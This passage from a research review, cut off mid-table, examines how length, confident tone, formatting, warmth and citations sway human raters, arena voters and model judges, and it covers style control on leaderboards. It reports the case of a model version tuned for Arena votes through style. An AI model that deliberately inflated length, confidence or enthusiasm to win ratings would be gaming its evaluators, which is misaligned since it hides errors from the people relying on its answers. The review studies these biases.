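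The answers also differed in more than length. ChatGPT's were more formal and more positive in tone, and participants correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, so some may have been reacting to the source. The study is therefore only weak evidence that length is why careful raters with tools miss errors, though it is good evidence that they miss many.

### When errors are cheap to find

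Raters penalise false statements more reliably when they can check them against a text on the same screen. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed summary comparisons that OpenAI had released, in which raters judged each summary against its source post or article. GPT-4 split every summary into single facts and checked each one against the source. They then compared features such as "very short" or "two invented facts". When raters preferred one summary, every feature found only in that summary counted as beating every feature found only in the other.

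The features raters liked best varied between tasks, but those they liked least were fairly constant: too little text, too much material off the main point, and invented facts. The method makes a strong assumption, since a summary that wins because it is accurate also gets credit for its length and vocabulary. GPT-4 may also have missed some invented facts. Still, the contrast with Wu and Aji's crowdworkers fits the idea that the effort of checking facts affects raters' judgments.

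### Newer models and better raters

Better raters reduce the problem but don't remove it. Wu and Aji's experts penalized serious errors but not single minor ones. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues had years of practice and were judging answers from a 2026 model, yet they still strongly preferred the longer memo, although nobody had planted errors in those memos. Nobody seems to have directly repeated Wu and Aji's design with current models and raters trained to check facts, so any claim about the size of the effect today is partly guesswork.

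In the nearest recent experiment with planted errors, participants judged whether answers were correct, not which they preferred. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 problems from a critical thinking test that employers use. Each problem came with an analysis and a conclusion from OpenAI's GPT-5. In seven of the 15, the researchers left the reasoning alone but made the conclusion wrong, so a participant could catch the error by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning.

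| Length of the wrong response | Estimated chance of catching the error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

Random guessing would have caught 50% of the wrong answers. These participants earned $70 an hour, most of them did analytical work for a living, and they were judging only correctness. They accepted most correct responses, at estimated rates of 71% to 81%, so their main problem was that they believed the model too readily.

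The evidence on length is much weaker. Participants caught slightly fewer errors in short responses than in long ones, which, if the pattern is real, contradicts the simple idea that length hides errors. But there were only seven wrong responses across three length groups, or two to three per group on average, so a single hard problem could shift a whole group's result. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the "long" ones were only about a paragraph.

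In the experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This could plausibly lead raters who want the correct answer to prefer a longer one, because they take the fuller explanation as a sign of correctness.

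Stronger models make fewer errors on easy questions, so there are far fewer cases where length could mislead raters. The remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot than Floga. Extra length may also lead a model to add lower-confidence claims, as it did in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues tested. Those claims may come late in the answer, where raters are most likely to have stopped reading.

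*Preferred, Not Safer* found a similar pattern in difficult medical cases. Models failed far more often on accuracy and harmlessness when the patient description was long. Yet they rarely declined to answer or referred the case to someone else, whether the description was long or short. A rater would therefore seldom have found a warning that the case was beyond the model's ability.

### Model judges and concise answers

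People sometimes choose the concise answer when a model judge chooses the long one. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that call for an explanation. On a test sample, they counted the cases where a model judge disagreed with the human choice:

| Model judge | People chose the shorter answer, the judge the longer | People chose the longer answer, the judge the shorter |
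|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer 59% of the time. For Llama 4 Scout the figure was 54%, close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference. Jahan and colleagues interpret the first two rows as a bias towards length. That interpretation depends on how often people chose the shorter answer overall, which the table doesn't report. If people chose the shorter answer in 59% of all pairs, a judge that made its mistakes at random would produce the same split as GPT-4o. If people chose the longer answer more often than not, the judges' preference for length is stronger than the table suggests.

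The dataset is also poorly suited to finding cases where people preferred wrong answers to right ones. About 70% of the sample that Jahan and colleagues analysed came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preference" is a difference in votes between two people's comments. Nobody verified the answers by hand. An automated factuality score contributed little to predicting the human choice, with a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.59 for coherence, 0.41 for completeness and 0.17 for conciseness. These weights suggest that voters like complete, well-organized answers without padding, but the low weight for factuality may reflect a weak measure as much as voters' indifference to accuracy.

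Newer model judges can ignore length when they have a list of points to look for. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges scored six sets of answers against written criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But the three sets from GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 230 characters an answer and scored 0.875 on average, while the three from Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 520 characters and scored 0.868. If length itself had raised scores, Claude Sonnet 5's answers should have scored clearly higher. Longer answers to a given question scored higher because they covered more of the criteria, and a model that covered the same points in fewer words scored about as well.

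## Confident tone and missed factual errors

A developer who worries that raters reward length can ask them to score accuracy separately. This works only if surface cues don't affect the accuracy score, and confident wording seems to distort it. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave assertive (confidently worded) answers higher overall scores and marked fewer factual errors in them, although a closer check found more.

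### Hidden instructions that changed the tone

The researchers had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They sent the requests either with no added instruction or with one of four instructions that raters never saw. One told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not know the topic. Another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. The other two varied the complexity of the language, calling for either short words suited to a child or an expert's technical terms.

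Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 answers this produced. The first group gave overall scores from 1 to 5, the second marked which kinds of error each answer contained, and the third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Using separate groups was sensible because someone who has just rated an answer as confident may carry that impression into the search for errors. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although the group also rated simple answers as less assertive.

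An instruction to sound authoritative could also change how often a model is wrong. To allow for this, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and treated their own verdicts as an estimate of the truth. The last column below divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate:

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers | Implied share caught |
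|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers were told to look facts up, but they missed most errors even when the models answered in their ordinary tone. Tone also led them to rank the first three kinds of answer for accuracy in the reverse of the order given by the researchers' error counts. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, which the crowdworkers rated least accurate. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' accuracy scores would have chosen the authoritative instruction, which produced the most errors of the three.

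### How much the shares can tell

The shares are only rough estimates, because dividing one rate by the other assumes that every error a crowdworker marked was real. Of 100 cautious answers, about 12 contained an error, and crowdworkers marked about seven as containing one. The published rates don't show whether all seven were among the 12 or whether some were correct answers that merely sounded doubtful.

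The researchers also found few wrong answers. Their percentages fit 12 wrong answers out of 59 with no instruction, 6 out of 48 for the cautious answers and 14 out of 57 for the authoritative ones. If they had found 8 errors in the cautious answers instead of 6, the share caught would have been 43% instead of 57%.

Chance could explain the whole difference between the error rates the researchers found for cautious and authoritative answers. If tone had no effect on accuracy and all three kinds of answer were wrong 19.5% of the time, the combined rate, crowdworkers would have caught 36% of the errors in cautious answers, 22% in answers written without a tone instruction and 11% in authoritative answers. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but the share caught is still about three times as high for cautious answers as for authoritative ones.

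A confident tone may make raters worse at telling correct statements from errors, or just more reluctant to mark anything as an error. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but the distinction hardly matters for the accuracy score, since confident answers appear more accurate either way.

Two other kinds of error followed the same pattern. Crowdworkers marked 8.5% of cautious answers for misrepresenting information in the request, while the researchers marked 14.6%. For authoritative answers, the figures were 2.6% and 19.3%. Raters could often find these errors by comparing the answer with the text in front of them. Repetition is even easier to check, yet crowdworkers marked it in 1.2% of authoritative answers and the researchers in 10.5%. Noticing repetition doesn't require looking anything up, so the effort of doing so can't explain why raters missed it, and the influence of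 an early good impression fits better.

The yes-or-no form may have added to the misses, because raters had no way to record that they couldn't settle a fact. People also seem less willing to say they don't know when an AI is available. In two experiments for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants working alone declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. Just having the option to ask an AI nearly eliminated this. These participants were answering questions rather than rating answers, so the comparison with raters is imperfect.

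### Other explanations for the result

Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them. Length doesn't directly explain why crowdworkers found more errors in them, but raters in the earlier experiment had also marked more factual errors in very short answers. Part of the apparent effect of tone could therefore come from raters distrusting answers that seem too short, and this experiment can't separate the effects of tone and length.

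Refusals are a second complication. The cautious instruction raised the share of answers that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the table but report that including them made little difference to their conclusions. Still, dropping so many answers from one condition may leave an unrepresentative set, perhaps answers to easier requests.

Some of the cautious answers that remained were bad in other ways. When asked how to make sloe gin, one Cohere model replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin. The researchers found irrelevant material in 14.6% of cautious answers, compared with 5.3% of authoritative ones. The instruction told the model to act as if it did not know the topic, so raters had good reason to score many of these answers low. The result is much weaker evidence of how raters would judge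 an answer that is firm on most points and expresses doubt only where the model is likely to be wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that they were not neutral judges either. They had a hypothesis, and they could tell from an answer's tone which instruction had produced it. Their bias could have created the pattern only if they were stricter with authoritative answers than with cautious ones, since being strict with every answer would have raised all their error rates. The drop in crowdworkers' error marks from 7.1% to 2.2% doesn't depend on the researchers' judgments. They checked the answers to rule out the possibility that authoritative answers really were three times as accurate.

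Complexity serves as a partial control, because technical language might also impress raters. They caught about the same share of errors in simple and complex answers, so a hidden instruction that changes the style is not enough to produce the effect. Whichever instruction the model had received, the second group marked fewer errors in answers that the third group found more assertive.

### Is confidence rewarded, or doubt punished?

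Assertiveness correlated with overall scores at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This may be because raters like answers that sound sure, or because good answers sound sure when they give definite steps and specific details. The wording of the question probably strengthened the correlation. Raters in the third group scored how assertive and persuasive the answer was under the label "Persuasiveness", and calling an answer persuasive is close to calling it good.

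The hidden instructions are better evidence about cause, because the researchers used them to set the tone. Authoritative answers scored slightly higher than answers written with no instruction. Cautious answers scored lowest of all, and the drop was larger than the gain for authoritative answers.

Vote records also show little benefit from extra confidence. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) used software to measure nine features of style in three public collections of preference labels, keeping only pairs of answers with similar content. In one collection, a more authoritative tone lowered the odds of being preferred by 11.1%. The other two showed no significant effect. Persuasiveness, which Hosking and colleagues had combined with assertiveness, raised the odds by 17.9% in the same collection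 where an authoritative tone lowered them, so the two can have opposite effects.

Adding "I'm certain" to an AI's answer has almost no effect on whether people rely on it, probably because a plain statement already sounds confident. Adding "I'm not sure" makes them much less likely to rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt.

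### Answers that admit limits

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, looked for this dislike of doubt in about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two models and pick the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo scored both answers on 29 properties, including whether the model admitted limits. A regression estimated how often an answer would win if it scored higher than the other on one property and the same on the rest. A figure above 50% means people like the property.

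Admitting limits came among the three least-liked properties in all six kinds of conversation that the researchers highlight, from requests for advice to factual questions. The dislike was strongest for unsafe requests and for conversation, which included small talk and questions about values. Accuracy earned only a modest reward:

| The answer is ahead on having fewer | Wins with people | Wins with GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
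|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

GPT-4-Turbo also did the labelling, so a judge that identifies errors the same way has an advantage over people in this table. The researchers agreed with 93.1% of its scores for properties such as admitting limits but with only 85.1% of the errors it detected. Mislabelled errors would make people look more indifferent to accuracy than they are.

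"Admitting limits" also covers different behaviours. A model may say that it isn't sure of a date, that it has no opinions because it is an AI, or that it won't help with a request. The last two are probably the most common in small talk and unsafe requests. Someone who wanted an answer and got a refusal has reason to vote for the other model, so their vote isn't evidence of how they feel about honest doubt. The distinction seems to matter, since refusals lowered the PRISM ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed but cautionary phrases did not.

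Zhou and colleagues examined expressions of doubt and certainty in four datasets used to train a reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%, so both did slightly worse than plain text. In direct comparisons, texts expressing doubt were preferred 8% less often than those expressing certainty and 9% less often than plain ones. The researchers conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but do not favor certainty.

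That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The differences are small, and one of the four datasets is synthetic. The analysis also doesn't control for answer quality. A model may hedge more on questions it is more likely to get wrong, in which case raters who cared only about accuracy would still reject hedged answers more often.

Automated judges show a much clearer penalty for hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, reward models became an average of 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had model judges compare answers from GPT-4o with those from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time when neither model hedged, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. No study seems to have directly tested how human raters choose between hedged and unhedged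 versions of the same correct answer, so the size of their penalty remains uncertain.

People may also differ in how much doubt they want to hear. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment with science news in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect. It predicts that people with a strong need for firm answers would prefer that an assistant not disclose its uncertainty. An average preference near zero could therefore combine opposite preferences, and the choice of raters would determine which one enters the training data.

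### Tone with length held apart

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* varied tone and length separately, unlike the experiment with hidden instructions. In one set of experiments, 179 people read explanations that were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer, each in three lengths. The shortest explanations, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

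For all three models tested, people became surer that the answer was right with each increase in stated confidence. Every wording appeared at every length, so distrust of short answers can't explain the effect. Participants were estimating accuracy, so the result supports the main claim that tone affects judgments of accuracy as well as overall liking.

The participants had little else to judge by. When they overrode the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. A crowdworker assessing an answer about specialist law or medicine may well be in the same position.

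In such cases, relying on tone is reasonable if tone tracks accuracy, but it generally did not. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about reliability that the models' wording did not convey.

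People's estimates improved when the wording matched those probabilities, so that answers with low probabilities sounded unsure. This result comes from judgments selected after the experiment because the wording and the probabilities happened to match. Participants could better tell when to distrust the model, but they didn't answer more questions correctly, since they didn't know what to answer instead.

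### When people make good use of doubt

An AI system's hedging can help people even when it doesn't match whether the answer is right, if the system is unreliable and people can check its answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. The engine was wrong half the time. In two groups it also hedged half the time, whether or not it was right.

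First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. People who saw these hedges also gave more correct answers than people who saw none, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers from the system. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker, statistically insignificant effects. A system that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than guessing, so almost any reason to check other sources should help. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same random hedges could easily do more harm than good.

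Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, show how much depends on placement. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI, here GPT-4.1, picks it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen. In the recordings, 64% of its choices were wrong. The 210 participants took the person's place, read the AI's messages and decided whether to accept each move. Four of the five groups saw only messages:

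| What the AI's messages contained | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Original text and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model had reported being unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones with the original messages. A precise description cut their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, although the AI sounded about as confident (85.7 out of 100, against 85.5 before). Details that people can check therefore help even if the tone stays the same.

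Hedges on wrong moves helped considerably more and barely reduced acceptance of correct ones. The researchers could place them so well only because they knew which moves were wrong. When they relied on the model's own reports of uncertainty, acceptance fell by more than 18 points for correct moves and by only 7 for wrong ones, compared with the description alone. On these moves, the model's reports separated right from wrong no better than chance, so people have good reason to dislike hedging from such a model.

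People can learn to use an AI's expressions of doubt when they are reliable. In a 50-round game by Zhou and colleagues, participants earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for choosing to look the answer up instead. In one version, the AI expressed certainty only when it was right and doubt only when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones.

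Misplaced confidence harmed participants' decisions for longer than misplaced doubt did. In a second version, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and participants made only 86% of their decisions correctly in the remaining rounds, even though its wording was reliable again. When the AI had been wrongly doubtful five times, they recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless ones, so the exact figures probably overstate how well people learn.

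The game measured whether people relied on answers, not which answers they preferred, and players learned after every round whether they had decided well. A rater who compares two answers about sloe gin usually gets no such feedback, so if the confident recipe is wrong and the rater doesn't check it, they have no reason to treat the next confident answer differently.

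## Length, formatting and warmth in large records of votes

Experiments with planted errors or hidden instructions rarely involve more than a few hundred raters. Public comparison sites have collected hundreds of thousands of votes from people who get almost no instructions. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. The site doesn't pay voters or ask them to check facts or put accuracy before style.

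Voters judge answers to their own prompts, so they know better than a hired rater what they wanted. Their votes are therefore good evidence of their own tastes, but weaker evidence of the public's, because people who choose to visit the site and vote may differ from everyone else.

### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, asked why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributes the rankings partly to length and formatting, and introduces style control to hold both fixed.

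Arena's basic ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one score for each language model. Style control adds four terms to the difference between two models' scores:

score difference = (*a* − *b*) + *w*<sub>1</sub> × length + *w*<sub>2</sub> × lists + *w*<sub>3</sub> × headers + *w*<sub>4</sub> × bold

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of models A and B. The length term measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and the other three compare the answers' formatting in the same way. The regression estimates each coefficient *w* from the votes.

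To measure the difference in length, LMSYS divides it by the combined length of the two answers, in tokens:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A gap of 20 tokens is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the result is −0.33, and negligible between answers of 500 and 520, where it is −0.02. LMSYS then rescales these results so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference. It does the same for lists, headers and bold text, which makes the four coefficients comparable.

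The regression finds the model scores and coefficients that make the actual votes most probable. It can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because the same model writes the longer answer in some votes and the shorter one in others. If the model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the difference to length. The style-controlled ranking then uses only the model scores, as if both answers in every pair had the same length and formatting.

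Suppose A's answer has 500 tokens and B's has 300. The difference divided by the total is 200/800, or 0.25. If the standard deviation of this ratio is also 0.25, A's answer is one standard deviation longer. LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, so if the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%. Now suppose B's strength coefficient is 0.3 higher than A's. With answers of equal length, B would win 57% of the time. A's extra length cuts B's lead to 0.051 and its win rate to 51%.

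### Length first, formatting second

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with length alone and with formatting alone:

| Feature | All four | Length alone | Formatting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | |
| Lists | 0.031 | | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | | 0.056 |

Length mattered much more than formatting. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all three of lists, headers and bold text would win only about 52% of the time against an equally long answer from an equally strong model. Lists seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out of its analysis, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

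The control changed the rankings considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

Length matters less on Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 French-language votes on 116 models, with length, formatting and several features of language in one regression. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, enough to turn an even contest into 52% to 48%. Bold text raised the odds by 11.0%, and a more varied vocabulary by 16.8%. The coefficients are not directly comparable with Arena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference in tokens, not the relative difference.

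The French answers were also long, with a median of 691 tokens. Extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that scores rose with length and then leveled off.

Bold text raised the odds of winning a vote by 15.8% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. Perhaps voters rely less on layout once they have seen how a model handles a follow-up question. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

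### Cheerful answers and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to Arena's style control. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant enthusiastic, encouraging and cheerful.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive ones beat neutral ones 59% of the time. These raw rates also reflect whatever tends to accompany a positive tone, such as a stronger model or a longer answer. In the regression, which controls for these factors, very positive answers had a coefficient of 0.029 and neutral ones −0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. Warmth seems to win votes, but probably far fewer than the raw rates suggest.

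Voters do not always prefer the warmer answer. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users asked for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

Emoji had a coefficient of −0.004, close to zero, but that average seems to combine strong and opposite tastes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 115,000 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 with a model that lets tastes vary by voter. The average voter slightly favoured emoji, but an estimated 46% of voters disliked them.

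### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

A developer that knows what voters like can build a model to suit them. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but it had entered a different version, labelled experimental, on Arena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules.

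In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the public version the same prompts and had a model judge compare its answers with the Arena version's. In nearly every pair, the judge found the Arena version's answer wordier and more enthusiastic, with more bold and italic text. The Arena version also dropped in the ranking when *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* controlled for style, tone and emoji. Both findings suggest that the Arena version's style helped it win votes, although its answers may also have differed from the public version's in content.

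*From Lists to Emojis* reports that other models can rank higher by exploiting the same preferences, and that reward models also give higher scores to answers with lists, bold text or emoji.

### How the sites treat style now

Style control has become the normal way to rank models by votes. Arena showed its style-controlled text ranking by default in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the site's scores. Compar:IA also applies style control by default. On its live site in July 2026, the control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

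Arena now corrects for other influences in the same way. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two terms added in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. One offsets an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other offsets an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the chat. Arena no longer relies on votes alone to rank AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Since June 2026, a separate ranking has used signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again.

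### Longer and slower answers on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI launched a rival ranking in September 2025. Its users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally shows them a second model's answer to compare, with both models' names hidden. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Assuming an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect the vote, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

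A gap of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, is very large. The rates are also unadjusted, so they include the advantage of any strong model that writes long answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models on the site, ranked 1st before style control and 4th after it.

Formatting gave some models an advantage that had little to do with their writing. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text where other models used headings and bold type, and Scale AI showed the text without changing its formatting. When Scale AI held formatting fixed, o3 rose from 9th to 5th.

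Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Another possible explanation is that some slow models reason through a problem before answering, which may improve their answers. If so, controlling for loading time underrates those models. With loading time held fixed, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons first fell from 2nd to 7th. In direct comparisons between Claude models with and without this reasoning, it helped mainly on hard prompts, and most prompts on the site were not hard.

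Scale AI sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in a ranking that advertises the value of human judgments. It promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, and to hold back similar data for at least 60 days. This makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the ranking, but it prevents outsiders from checking the figures of 20% and 67%.

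### Citations that do not support the claim

Voters can easily see how many sources an answer cites, but they have to open the sources to check whether they support the answer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,650 votes on models that search the web before answering. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209).

For about 800 conversations, the researchers then used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. By these coefficients, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

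If voters had checked the sources, irrelevant citations should have helped much less than supporting ones. The simplest explanation is that most voters didn't open the links. But some of the "irrelevant" citations led to loosely related pages, or to pages whose content the answer had overstated only slightly, so the claims may still have been true. Miroyan and colleagues also describe their results as correlations, and answers with more citations may make more claims.

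In one part of the study, the researchers switched off citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary Arena site. The version with search won 143 contests, lost 156 and tied 245. On Search Arena, models with search beat the version without it by 126 to 90. Visible citations may have contributed to that lead, but the prompts may have too, since people who visit a search site ask more questions that need up-to-date information.

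The same votes suggest that people favor longer answers more strongly when there is more to say. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions. An answer one standard deviation longer would win about 58% of the time overall and 54% on simple factual questions.

### Whose tastes the votes record

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for cues without choosing the cues in advance. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network to describe the difference between two answers with a few features from a list of 32. They then used a language model to put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning when length was held fixed.

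The preferences that a dataset can measure are distinct from those that its raters express. If no two answers in a dataset differ in humour, the votes can't show whether people like jokes. Two projects, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to talk with the model about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately different answers to each prompt, and these differed mostly in content. The developer's choice of which answers to compare therefore determines which cues can affect the labels.

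Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate on Arena by 19 percentage points. LMSYS's small coefficients do not necessarily contradict this, because Movva and colleagues measured all the formatting together and did not control for which model wrote each answer. In the French data, the estimated effect of bold text on the odds of winning fell from 29.1% to 11.0% when the researchers controlled for the model.

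Preferences for warmth and informality differ between datasets. Flippant jokes helped answers on Arena and Reddit but hurt them in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, the 2022 Anthropic dataset whose raters mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Arena voters liked an informal tone, whereas PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Findeis and colleagues, using a different method, also found that PRISM participants preferred politer, less casual language. But PRISM participants were discussing subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to go wrong, so the difference may be due more to the topics than to the people.

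A fairer comparison gives the same answers to different raters. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, has two judgments of each pair from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues measured how much each group favoured various traits with a number they call strength:

strength = agreement × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait. Agreement, measured only on those pairs, is 1 if raters always choose the answer with more of the trait, 0 if they choose it half the time and −1 if they never do.

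| The answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| is more concise | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

In pairs where one answer was clearly wordier, experts chose it about 65% of the time and non-experts about 68%. Experts' preference for length was only slightly weaker.

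Strength is useful for finding the traits that most affect a whole dataset, but it can make a strong preference look weak if the trait is rare. On Arena, refusing to answer had a strength of only −0.05, against 0.16 for being more verbose. But Movva and colleagues found that refusals lowered an answer's win rate there by 31 points, more than any other feature. Refusals came up in only about 16% of the Arena data, and multiplying 0.16 by −0.31 gives about −0.05, the same as the strength. The exact match is partly luck, because the two teams used different samples and methods.

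Individuals also differ within a single dataset. In Community Alignment, an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists, although most raters strongly preferred lists. On Arena, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of voters prefer answers without tables, but only 9% prefer shorter answers. Their data do not show which votes came from the same person, so some of this variation may come from one person wanting different things on different days.

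### Style or unmeasured quality?

The main objection to style control, raised by LMSYS itself, is that length is confounded with quality. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so holding length fixed takes credit away from the model that wrote it, no matter how many votes are collected.

One response is to measure more of the quality. Fradkin and colleagues had a model judge, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. They then estimated how the average voter would choose between two answers that differed in only one respect:

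| Difference between the answers | Expected win rate of the first |
|---|---|
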